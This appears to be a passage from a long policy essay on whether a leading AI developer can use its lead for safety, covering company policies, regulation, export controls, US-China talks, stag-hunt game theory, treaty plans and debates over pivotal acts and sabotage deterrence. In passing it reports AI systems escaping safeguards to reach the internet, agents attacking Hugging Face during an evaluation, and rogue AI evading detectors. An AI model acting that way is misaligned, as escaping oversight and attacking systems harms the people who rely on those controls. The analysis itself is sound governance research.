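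OpenAI's reason was that a rival's unguarded system raises the risk for everyone and limits how much good OpenAI's own safeguards can do. This argument is strong for misuse. If two models can give equally good help with a biological weapon and only one refuses, a terrorist will use the other. The argument is much weaker for misalignment, because each misaligned system is a separate source of danger. Suppose two developers' systems each have an independent 10% chance of escaping and causing a catastrophe. The combined risk is 19%. If one developer's safeguards cut its system's chance to 1%, the combined risk falls to about 11%, even though the other developer has done nothing.

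The condition that a developer remain more protective than its rival stops it from lowering its safeguards to the rival's level, but the least careful company still determines how far safeguards can fall. If every other developer had the same clause and used it fully, they would all end up slightly safer than that company.

Anthropic made a similar change in February 2026. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy had promised to pause development if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0 made a delay depend on Anthropic having a significant lead over its competitors, which wrote the idea of burning a lead into company policy. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier.

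The argument is reasonable if the rivals are less careful and would catch up quickly, but the top American companies are usually too close together for any of them to have a significant lead. Two evenly matched companies with this policy could both want to delay and still both carry on, because each could truthfully say it had no significant lead. The policy also lets Anthropic judge what counts as significant, at a time when it would have strong commercial reasons to decide its lead was too small.

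A promise to slow down if everyone else does would avoid this trap. It can be easier to believe than an unconditional promise that a company would probably abandon under pressure, and it gives the other companies a reason to join. But each company has to be able to see whether the others are complying, and this may be the best argument for embedded evaluators. Anthropic made a pledge of this kind earlier in 2026, according to Tech Trenches, which dismissed it as one that would never have to be kept because some rival would always refuse. That is too harsh, for the reasons above and because Anthropic's policy is only a minimum. The company has since delayed a training run without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

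### Developers outside the norm

Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Amodei himself as saying that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". The companies most willing to adopt a precaution are usually the ones that were already fairly careful, so a norm can spread to most of the industry while removing very little of the danger. Suppose that nine careful developers each contribute 0.001 a year to the hazard rate, and one reckless developer contributes 0.05. If all nine adopt a norm that halves their contributions, the ten-year risk of catastrophe falls from 45% to 42%. If only the reckless developer adopted it, the risk would fall to 29%.

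The pressures that spread a norm are also weakest on the rivals whose cooperation the leader most needs. A developer in China probably competes with Anthropic for very few recruits, and its government may treat the norm as a trick. According to Alberto, the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's call for a slowdown as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly.

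Some Chinese developers have made safety commitments anyway. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was one of the sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. But those commitments let each company choose its own thresholds. Z.ai has since released GLM-5.2, whose hacking abilities are only months behind Anthropic's, to everyone, including people who have made no safety commitments.

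## Policy leverage: turning a lead into laws and agreements

A law can bind a developer who ignores every norm, and a treaty can extend that rule to developers in other countries. A leading company can't enact a law or sign a treaty, but a lead may help in three ways. A leading company has *influence on its own government*, because officials want its advice and products. A leading state has *bargaining power over other states*, which may want its chips, its models or a promise that it will slow down. And whoever has the most capable model has *evidence of danger* that nobody else can produce yet.

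### What Anthropic wants from Congress

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argues that the United States should regulate frontier models much as it regulates aircraft. Until then, Anthropic had mostly supported transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests, and report serious incidents. Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed the biggest ones, but he thinks the risks are now clear enough for binding rules.

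Anthropic's proposal covers models above a threshold of computing power. A qualified third party would test each one for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could block the release. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

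A power to block releases can't prevent damage that a system does before its release, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. Amodei's November essay addresses more of this danger by proposing rules that apply before release. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), companies would also have to assess the risks before each new training run and before using a model internally. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* reports that Amodei wants the government to be able to halt development of a model that has become too powerful to contain easily. He also wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train future ones. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days.

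Such a law would force every American developer to give up part of its lead. If it delayed each new model by the full 90 days, a six-month lead over China would last for two generations of models and a twelve-month lead for four. The actual loss would be smaller, because developers could keep using older models for research. But a country that waits alone will eventually lose its lead, so Amodei also supports three bills that would tighten export controls.

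Amodei's September essay asked developers to coordinate on the pace of progress, and countries to cooperate. He had come to believe that investing in safety wasn't enough unless capabilities also advanced more slowly. By November, he thought only a law could ensure widespread compliance. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own essay a few hours after Amodei's, proposing limits on how far superintelligent systems can exceed human abilities. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI also wants common industry standards, so that companies that spend longer on safety don't lose out to faster ones.

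### How much of this comes from a lead

Existing laws do much less. Amodei says Anthropic helped to pass three state transparency laws in 2025 and early 2026: SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. The public can learn through these laws that a model is dangerous, but they don't create a testing regime with the power to stop its use, as a regulator can ground an aeroplane. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, is closer to Amodei's plan for authorised private testers, but certification would be voluntary for developers. The White House Accord is voluntary too.

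Anthropic's lead probably had little to do with the transparency laws. According to Amodei's dates, most or all of them came before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. Lobbying by a large AI company may well have helped, but a company in second place can lobby for transparency just as easily.

Mythos Preview is the best example of evidence that did require a lead. Amodei says it proved "beyond doubt" that AI models are now tools of national strategic consequence. He also says many policymakers have become more open to acting. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but a company six months behind would have shown officials something they had already seen. Anthropic produced more evidence of this kind on 30 November, when it disclosed that unreleased Claude models had helped develop a new algorithm related to lattice-based cryptography. Two major encryption standards depend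 on this branch of mathematics. If the algorithm leads to a practical attack, a warning will be most useful before other developers' models can find the same attack.

A frontier developer can also supply evidence by accident. OpenAI paused most training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, after one of them got around security safeguards to reach the internet. The incident may have alarmed officials as much as any deliberate demonstration, and it didn't require a cautious developer to be in the lead.

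The prospects for a federal law have improved for reasons that have even less to do with a lead. The Business Times credits sweeping Democratic victories in the midterm elections and growing public concern about security and the economy. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had also called on the US government to prepare to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to a report by the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. They had influence because they worked at frontier companies, not all of which could have been in the lead.

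Evidence from a frontier model may also arrive too late for Congress to pass a law. Amodei says Congress can take several years to act, and worries that policymakers' early steps are at least a year behind AI's progress. If an open-weight model matches a new cyber capability four to seven months later, as AISI's recent measurements suggest, the lead is long enough to warn Congress but probably too short for it to write a law from scratch. Having a bill ready would help more than a slightly longer lead.

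A company that warns about AI's dangers may also profit from the rules it proposes. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), AI video start-up co-founder Brivael Le Pogam argues that such rules suit companies that can afford large legal teams and would let them shut out competitors. A threshold based on computing power would exempt most small companies, but a new entrant at the frontier would still find it harder to pay for the tests than Anthropic, which had just raised $81.3 billion on the stock market, would.

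Le Pogam also objects that Amodei ignores whether regulators would behave well. This isn't quite fair, since Anthropic's June proposal limits the regulator to four risks and calls for protection against political favouritism. But a government with the power to halt a company's most important product could easily abuse that power, and a leading company with friends in that government would be well placed to benefit.

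### Keeping a lead through export controls

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition between the US and China, is about the second kind of leverage, which belongs to states. It argues that if the US and its allies act now, they could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over Chinese developers by 2028, mainly because of their advantage in chips. It cites a forecast that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that, with stronger restrictions, America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

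Chinese developers have stayed much closer than this gap suggests, and Anthropic blames two loopholes. The first is that they get American chips by smuggling them or by using data centres abroad. For example, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The second is that Chinese developers *distil* American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers, often collected through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic wants the US government to close both loopholes.

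The paper also links this lead to safety, because in a close race companies feel pressure to skip tests and governments fear that regulation will make them fall behind. A large lead would relieve that pressure and give the US "significant leverage" to persuade Beijing to cooperate. Anthropic supports talking to Chinese experts about safety, but thinks the talks are most likely to succeed when the US is far ahead.

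A lead doesn't guarantee that a government will regulate, though, because it removes one argument against regulation but leaves the commercial ones. Trump says America leads "by a lot", and has said he is open to reasonable regulation if it doesn't destroy trillions of dollars of value. But at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he promised not to allow "any form of globalist regulation".

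Export controls are mildly coercive, though some are more so than others. A country that refuses to sell its best chips hasn't taken anything away from the buyer, who can still try to make its own. Controls that also restrict what happens in other countries are harder to defend. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* describes a rule of 16 November 2026 that requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the US. A Malaysian data centre willing to rent chips to a Chinese company may therefore be unable to get them.

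It is also hard to use the same controls both to preserve a lead and to bargain. If the US will never sell China its best chips, it can't offer them in return for restraint. Anthropic's paper proposes tighter controls but no terms for lifting them. Amodei's June essay comes closer to a bargain, with a coalition of democracies that share chips with one another and deny them to outsiders. Any country that met the coalition's standards could in principle join. But one standard is to reject repression with AI, so the Chinese government would have to change how it rules as well as how its companies test their models. It might accept the safety tests much more readily.

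This leverage could also weaken. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it can buy under licence, while it tries to build its own. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* also quotes him as saying China is "probably many years behind" in chips. If so, there is still time to trade access for restraint. But Trump has already suggested selling China the better Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, and Head Topics mentions no safety condition.

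### Why the race may not be a prisoner's dilemma

Two states that both want to survive might agree to slow down without being offered chips in return. Carlsmith gives the example of two countries that could each rush to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Suppose you lead one of them. If you build it and your rival doesn't, you expect a 50% chance of extinction, and otherwise a world order that favours you. If your rival builds it first, you expect a 60% chance of extinction, and otherwise a world order that favours your rival. If neither of you rushes, you expect a 10% chance of eventual extinction, and otherwise a world order somewhere in between.

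To see what each country would do, put extinction at 0, an order that favours you at 1 and one that favours your rival at 0.5. A shared order is halfway between the last two, at 0.75. Assume that if both rush, each has an even chance of finishing first, and that only the winner's system matters. Your expected outcomes are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
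| You rush | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.35 |

You do better by matching your rival, whether that means rushing when it rushes (0.35 rather than 0.2) or holding back when it holds back (0.675 rather than 0.5). The same is true for your rival if it sees the situation the same way. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they expect the other to leave. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, by contrast, each side would do better by rushing whatever the other did.

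Trust matters a lot in a stag hunt. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice if you think your rival is more than 46% likely to do the same. Carlsmith warns that expecting the worst can therefore be self-fulfilling.

Different beliefs or values change the game:

- *You hate the thought of your rival winning.* If you value a world order that favours your rival below about 0.11, you do better by rushing even when it holds back. Both countries would still prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.
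- *You trust your own system.* If you put its risk below 32.5% instead of 50% and leave the other numbers alone, the result is again a prisoner's dilemma.
- *You don't believe in the danger at all.* A slowdown then gains you nothing, and you might refuse even a perfectly enforced one.
- *A second system adds to the danger.* If both countries build superintelligence and the risks are independent, the chance of extinction is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4, or 80%. A joint race is then worth only 0.15 to you, so you should hold back even if your rival doesn't.

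The second of these is the most worrying for a protective lead, because a leader has good reasons to think itself safer than its rivals. Anthropic points out that only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of last year. It also cites a US government finding that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. These findings suggest weaker protection against misuse, but they don't show that an American superintelligence would be safe. A leader that confuses protection against misuse with safe superintelligence might give up on cooperating in a stag hunt, even though cooperation could have succeeded.

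### How a lead changes the game

The table assumes an even race. Suppose instead that the leader would finish first 90% of the time.

| If both countries rush | Even race | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of finishing first | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| Expected outcome | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Confidence in the other's restraint needed to hold back | 46% | 61% | 15% |

This supports Anthropic's claim that a follower has more reason to cooperate when it is far behind. The follower gains 0.445 from a mutual slowdown, because it would otherwise probably lose the race. But the leader gains only 0.205 and needs much more confidence before it will hold back, so a growing lead also makes the leader harder to persuade.

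A leader might use this advantage to demand a world order that suits itself. If that order were worth only 0.5 to the follower, a mutual slowdown would still be worth 0.45 to it, far better than a race it expects to lose, so it would have good reason to sign. But once the leader had stopped, the follower could get 0.5 by secretly rushing, if nobody caught it in time. To remove this temptation, either the agreement must give the follower an outcome worth at least 0.56 or the leader must be able to detect cheating. The numbers are made up, but an agreement should probably leave the weaker side with something it wants to protect.

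### Two plans for an agreement

Two detailed proposals would have the leader give up its lead. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, published one of them, Plan A, in July 2026. Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing for Plan A, describes it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* as a future in which the US makes only good decisions and every other country behaves realistically. The US proposes a joint system of regulation, and China accepts because it shares some of the US's fears and, since it is losing the race, would be better off with an enforced tie.

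The agreement is supposed to work even if each side is trying to cheat. The steps are as follows:

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make.
2. They use customer records and the visible size of large data centres to locate the existing chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5%.
3. They move these chips to licensed data centres called "whitesites", where each side's auditors can see what the other is doing.
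4. They set a shared ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together, then pause for about ten years when AI reaches the level of the most brilliant people. During this pause, AI systems in secure data centres work on alignment.

The ceiling has to rise because a complete halt might not last. Alexander points to the nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely lasted two years, and to New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons until it expired in 2026. AI also becomes cheaper to train, and once a university's computers are enough to build a dangerous system, inspectors won't be able to find every project.

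China might also hide the remaining 1.5% of its chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion with them. That looks optimistic if algorithms keep improving at the rate Carlsmith cites elsewhere, which halves the computing power needed for a given level of performance every eight months. After about four years, a project with 1.5% of the original computing power could then match the best model that the full amount could have trained at the start. A small secret project would probably improve its algorithms more slowly, and matching an old model is much easier than starting an intelligence explosion. But the estimate matters because it determines how long the leader can safely wait.

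The other proposal, a draft treaty by MIRI researchers, predates Plan A. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would stop development until people can continue it safely. Aaron Scher and his co-authors acknowledge that this "cedes the U.S. technological lead", that the world would lose some benefits of AI, and that inspections could leak sensitive information, but they think racing would be worse. Under their plan, the US and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs, tracks chips and forbids research that could lead to superintelligence.

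| | Plan A | MIRI researchers' draft |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Develop AI as fast as seems safe | Stop progress towards superintelligence until it can be safe |
| What the leader gives up | Its lead and some secrecy | Its lead, some secrecy and the benefits of more capable AI |
| How each side checks the other | Locating chips and auditing the data centres that hold them | Tracking chips and checking their use, with further checks on research |
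| What happens to a violator | Auditors expose it, and the other side could resume its own development | Sanctions first, with sabotage or military force as a last resort |

The MIRI researchers' draft is much clearer about enforcement, but it relies on force as a last resort, even against countries that never signed. A state that freely joins the treaty has arguably accepted this, but attacking the data centres of a state that never joined would be coercion by any definition.

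Plan A isn't fully voluntary either. Two governments would take control of a supply chain that other countries also depend on. Alexander describes the other places with chip factories as "client states kept on very short leashes". Other countries would later receive data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth in return for following rules they had little real say in. The non-coercive part is the bargain between the two strongest countries. This bargain would still be much better than a race between them, and it would leave far fewer countries with a reason to fight.

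A leader that favours either plan would have to prepare early. Alexander says the technology for monitoring the data centres would take one or two years to get ready, which is as long as the whole lead Anthropic hopes to secure. The Institute for Progress recommends using existing talks with China to prepare for verification and draft joint guidelines on the risks of rapid AI progress. That would keep a deal possible without committing either side to one yet.

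### The talks between the US and China

The actual talks have much smaller aims. Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out chip export controls. Five days later, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents, and China confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which differ mainly in whether they call the technology "AI" or, as Trump prefers, "super intelligence".

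Bessent said in November that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This could be useful because a Chinese developer might adopt a good test without trusting the American government. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither side had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, and a warning that a dangerous system has escaped does little good if nobody has decided how to respond.

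According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included this. Neither government has explained how it would check compliance, and the agreement doesn't limit how capable their AI becomes. The two sides set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

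Some experts favor modest talks. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend that the two countries exchange technical practices, without discussing export controls or trying to negotiate an arms-control deal. They have some reason for caution, since a 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled. Leaving out export controls probably made it easier to start talking, but it also means the US isn't using its strongest bargaining chip to get safety concessions.

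### Whether a rival would trust the leader

In the two-country game, the follower needs only 15% confidence in the leader's restraint, but a growing lead may make even that hard to achieve. The follower can see that the leader now has less to gain from an agreement. It may also fear what the leader will do with a larger advantage, and so spend more on catching up or stealing the leader's models.

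There is plenty of evidence that China sees America's lead this way. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who compared Mythos Preview to a fully automatic Gatling gun facing people who were still sharpening their swords. In the editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), the state newspaper China Daily accuses the US of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China. The new chip rule came three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. China Daily has an interest in getting the restrictions lifted, so its complaint may be partly a negotiating position, but even an insincere complaint can make an agreement harder.

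American officials haven't done much to reassure China either. On 20 November, the day after the meeting, Bessent said "We must stay ahead" and Trump said "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). If Chinese officials believe Trump, they should expect the US to use any pause to win.

The distrust goes both ways. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that China has a history of taking the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations, so new AI rules would restrict the US more than China. If each side expects the other to cheat, better verification would help more than friendlier speeches. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* makes this argument by comparison with nuclear agreements, which inspections helped make possible between countries that didn't trust each other.

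The objection can't be completely right, because China agreed to the AI dialogue while the US was ahead and tightening its controls. But neither side has had to give up much for the dialogue so far, so it is weak evidence that China would accept a limit on its AI. Chinese experts' reaction to the American companies' calls for a slowdown may be a better guide. At a forum in Hong Kong shortly after the November essays, Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said that development matters more than anything else. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, thought the pace should depend on scientific evidence and the market rather than the appeals of powerful people with interests at stake.

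Yet Gong also proposed treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and mandatory incident reporting, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Amodei proposed something very similar for the US in June. Each country could adopt such standards at home without asking anyone to give up the race. The standards would make careless developers less common, but each government would still decide for itself when a system was safe enough, and a government that was losing the race would be under pressure to decide quickly.

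## Using the lead to stop rivals

A leader can also stop its rivals from building dangerous AI whether they agree or not. This lowers n in the hazard formula, the number of actors able to build a dangerous system. If n falls to one and stays there, the hazard depends only on the leader's own carelessness. Few defenders of this route like it, but they think the gentler routes will always leave some follower free to keep building dangerous AI.

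### The argument that no weak act is enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, makes the best-known version of this argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argues that whoever builds AGI first has to use it for a pivotal act, and his usual example is burning all the world's GPUs (the chips that train and run most AI). He says he doesn't advocate this. He chose it as a mild overestimate of the power needed to keep somebody else from destroying the world within six months to three years.

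Many people hope for something gentler, which Yudkowsky calls a "pivotal weak act". It would have to meet three conditions:

- The AI is *passively safe*, meaning too weak to do great harm even if it is misaligned.
- The act prevents every other AGI from destroying the world a year later.
- People couldn't simply do it now, without waiting for better AI.

Yudkowsky says nobody has found a way to stop every other AI project with a passively safe AI because no such way exists. He argues that stopping them all, including those whose owners will resist, takes a great deal of power, and an AI with that much power could also kill everyone. Using GPT-4 to post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter would be harmless and perhaps useful, but it wouldn't stop a careless company six months behind.

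The leader also cannot let its AI practise stopping rivals. Developers usually train an AI on a huge number of attempts at a task, most of which fail, but people would notice a single failed attempt to burn the world's GPUs. The AI would have to learn to behave well on safe tasks and then behave equally well on a dangerous one it had never tried.

Some of the premises are about AI and some are about politics.

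| Premise | What it is about | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Two years after the leader can destroy the world, five others can too | Both | Much slower progress, or tight control of chips and research |
| An AI that can stop every rival could also kill everyone | AI | A narrow system that can do the first and not the second |
| Good behaviour has to carry over from safe training to a dangerous task | AI | A realistic way to rehearse the act |
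| Powerful actors won't all hold back, and holding back only buys time | Politics, and how cheap AI becomes | A lasting agreement that covers chips and research |
| Nobody can stop the other projects without AI, because their owners resist and are about as strong | Politics | Governments that decide to stop them |

The argument depends on its last premise more than it seems to. Very few factories make the most advanced chips, and their host governments could close them with ordinary police. Doing so wouldn't count as a weak pivotal act, since it needs no AI, and it would be enormously expensive. But it shows that the power needed to stop a project depends on who is protecting it. Sending an inspector is enough to stop a company whose own government wants it to stop, whereas stopping one backed by a nuclear-armed state might take something like Yudkowsky's GPU-burner.

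Yudkowsky's argument therefore supports the conclusion that if governments won't act, only a dangerously powerful AI can stop every rival. It doesn't rule out using weaker AI to make it easier for governments to act, for instance by finding hidden data centres. He could reply that an agreement only postpones the danger unless progress in both chips and software stops everywhere. That is a serious reply, but it is a prediction about what governments will agree to and keep to, and experts on AI have no special authority on that.

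### What the intention does before the act

Shortly before *AGI Ruin* appeared, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch criticised plans of this kind in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He had heard dozens of people argue for them, at least a dozen of them seriously. He accepted that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue, one of them probably will cause it. But he denied that the first developer of AGI should therefore use it to destroy everyone else's hardware.

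His main objection is about the years before the act. A company that plans to shut down its competitors by force can't keep the plan secret for long, because people change jobs. Once competitors hear of it, they will fear for their property and perhaps their safety, and race harder to build a powerful system first. The company also has to recruit people willing to sabotage others for the greater good. In a later essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch points out that a chief executive would have to wonder whether they might leave with the AI on a thumb drive and act on their own idea of the greater good. And if the company gets a powerful system, its staff will feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can defend themselves.

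Critch does not object to force itself. He thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy computer hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI loose on the internet or an irresponsible nation building one unsafely, but that AGI companies should not be the ones planning to do it. He expects a company to develop surprising capabilities before it reaches AGI, and thinks it could show these to influential outsiders, who could then help to regulate.

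John Wentworth, the researcher who also commented on Carlsmith's essay, didn't believe the outsiders would act. He compared AI with gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more transmissible or more deadly. Its danger is much easier to understand than AI's, there is no large commercial incentive to continue, and scientists have demonstrated frightening results, yet the world hasn't banned it. That is still true four years later, although the US government restricted federal funding for the most dangerous experiments in May 2025.

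Wentworth also thought Critch had listed the costs of one plan without comparing it with the alternative. Critch answered that Wentworth was analysing the act as if nothing led up to it, and ignoring the trouble that intending it would cause beforehand. Wentworth replied that aiming to act alone raised the chance of a successful pivotal act "by multiple orders of magnitude", even after allowing for how others would react.

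A plan works only if the world survives until the plan is ready and the plan then succeeds. Suppose the world has an 80% chance of surviving that long if nobody plans to attack anyone, and a 40% chance if the leader's intentions set off a desperate race. The race halves the chance of a good outcome, so acting alone is still the better plan if it is more than twice as likely to succeed once it is ready. If Wentworth is right about the orders of magnitude, the harms Critch describes are real but too small to change which plan is better. But if an attack by one company is only slightly more likely to work than joint action by governments, those harms make joint action the better plan.

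Wentworth gave no argument for his estimate in this exchange, and another commenter gave a good one against it. If a company melted the world's GPUs, the commenter argued, every government would treat it as an enemy. Unless the company's AI could defeat all their armed forces, they would destroy the company, rebuild the chip factories and resume the race, angrier than before. To make the result last, the company would more or less have to become a world government. The commenter doubted that an AI capable of doing all this safely would be much easier to build than a fully aligned one. If it isn't, a pivotal act loses its main attraction. Someone replied that the AI might instead use propaganda, or release tiny machines that destroy GPUs and are very hard to eradicate, but offered these only to show that there were many options.

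A gradual increase in AI capability would make acting alone even harder. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that in a realistically slow takeoff, the first AGI couldn't make nanobots that melt GPUs and would have to start with more conventional methods, such as hacking into existing projects to sabotage them. The targets can recover from such attacks and retaliate.

### The dispute over an AI immune system

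Critch's alternative is a *pivotal process*, in which many companies and states each carry out part of the change. His example is the "AI immune system" mentioned earlier, which would make the whole internet much more secure and use a network of devices to shut down any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI. The devices would do this by emitting electromagnetic pulses (bursts of energy that wreck electronics). This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if different states and companies designed the devices, built them and installed them on their own territory. Critch thinks the process is safer because it happens piece by piece and doesn't alarm everybody at once. He admits that it requires a huge amount of coordination and doesn't predict that humanity will manage it.

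Yudkowsky replied by asking who would run the pulse emitters, how this "world global dictatorship", as he called it, would monitor every computer, and what violence it would use against countries that refused monitoring. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank that these things are scary, since a vague proposal sounds less frightening only because it leaves out the frightening details.

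This reply seriously weakens the example. A country that wants to run a forbidden system won't install a device that destroys it, so somebody has to install the device against that country's will or strike from outside. Other commenters on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* raised practical problems too. One compared the pulse emitters to missiles and asked what would happen if the system was in the United States and the suspected rogue AI was in China or Russia. They also asked how the system would tell a rogue AI from human hackers, an intelligence agency or researchers testing security. If the system watched 10,000 data centres and had a 0.1% chance of wrongly targeting each one in a given year, it would attack about ten innocent data centres a year.

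The commenters also disagreed about whether a rogue AI could hack the immune system. One said engineers can already build systems that are practically impossible to hack, using special-purpose hardware, programs that nobody can modify, redundant computers and very few inputs. Another answered that a detector for rogue AI must take in a lot of complicated information and needs constant updates, both of which make a system easy to hack. The second commenter seems right about the detector, but the first may be right about the switch that fires the emitter.

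But Yudkowsky's reply doesn't show that a pivotal process is the same thing as a pivotal act. Few people would equate a police force that answers to courts with a private army. If forty states agree to the devices and two refuse, the coercion falls on two states instead of forty-two, and no single company chooses the targets. Sanctions might persuade the two if they are small, but if one of them is China or the United States, the process has failed where agreement mattered most.

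Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, objected on different grounds, arguing that a choice can be less likely to cause a disaster without making one less likely to happen. American regulators who held back Covid-19 tests early in the pandemic reduced the harm from bad tests but allowed much more harm from a lack of testing. Similarly, a careful project that avoids causing a catastrophe by refusing to act alone may fail to prevent one. He worried that adding more institutions would slow the most careful developers while others caught up. He also thought there were milder acts than melting GPUs, such as running thousands of fast computer emulations of the best human thinkers, who could monitor the world's AI projects and intervene only where necessary.

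Critch's side can answer this because a group of states would usually be better than a single company at judging whether an emergency is real, though the group may take a year to do so.

Another commenter thought the developers' intentions hardly mattered, because an aligned AGI would talk them out of a bad pivotal act and into a good one. This misses Critch's point, because rivals have to react to a company's plans before its AGI exists, and they have no reason to expect that the AGI's advice will favour them.

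The participants ended no closer to agreement on the probabilities. Bensinger estimated that, if the future is saved, there is about a 2–5% chance that a pivotal process is what saves it. A commenter on the other side gave almost the same range for planned pivotal acts. Much of the difference comes from whether they expect AI to become dangerous suddenly or gradually, and neither could demonstrate which will happen. Nobody in the exchange described a way to stop an unwilling and well-protected follower without force. Critch, who discussed emergency weapons and pulse emitters, didn't claim to have one. They disagreed about who should control that force and whether a company should plan to use it before anyone has given it permission.

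### A national project

A government could more plausibly use a lead to stop rivals than a company could, because it can shut down domestic competitors by law and already has intelligence services and armed forces. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a scenario called the US National Project, in which the American government races to build advanced AI and then uses it to establish unilateral control over AI development worldwide. MIRI doesn't recommend this and prefers building the means for an internationally coordinated halt.

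For the project to end the acute risk period, four things would have to go right. The government has to bring the leading American developers under its control without losing so much time that China catches up. It has to keep foreign spies from stealing the results. Its AI has to be powerful enough to stop other countries' projects and safe enough to use. Then the government has to use it, and keep preventing new projects for as long as anyone could start one. If each step had a 60% chance of success, given that the earlier ones succeeded, the plan would have about a 13% chance of working.

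A national project answers one of Critch's objections, because an elected government has a better claim than a company to decide who may build what. But that claim doesn't extend to other countries. Chinese citizens can't vote in American elections, and their government would probably fear an American military project more than it fears Anthropic. Even if the project ended the danger from careless rivals, it could create a new one. A government that controlled the only advanced AI in the world would have no rival strong enough to restrain it, and its own citizens would have to hope that it gave the power up or used it well.

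### Deterrence by sabotage

The followers may not wait for the project to finish. This possibility is the basis of a form of deterrence described in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

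If China learned that the United States was close to building a superintelligence, it would have reason to sabotage the project. The United States might be able to use the system to dominate China, or it might lose control of the system, and then everyone might die. The United States would have the same reason to sabotage a Chinese project if China were ahead. Sabotage could begin with spies and insiders who quietly spoil training runs, move on to cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and end with bombing the data centres. Because each country expects this, neither should try to race for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang combine this deterrence with investment in domestic chip factories and tight control of AI chips to keep them from terrorists and other malicious actors.

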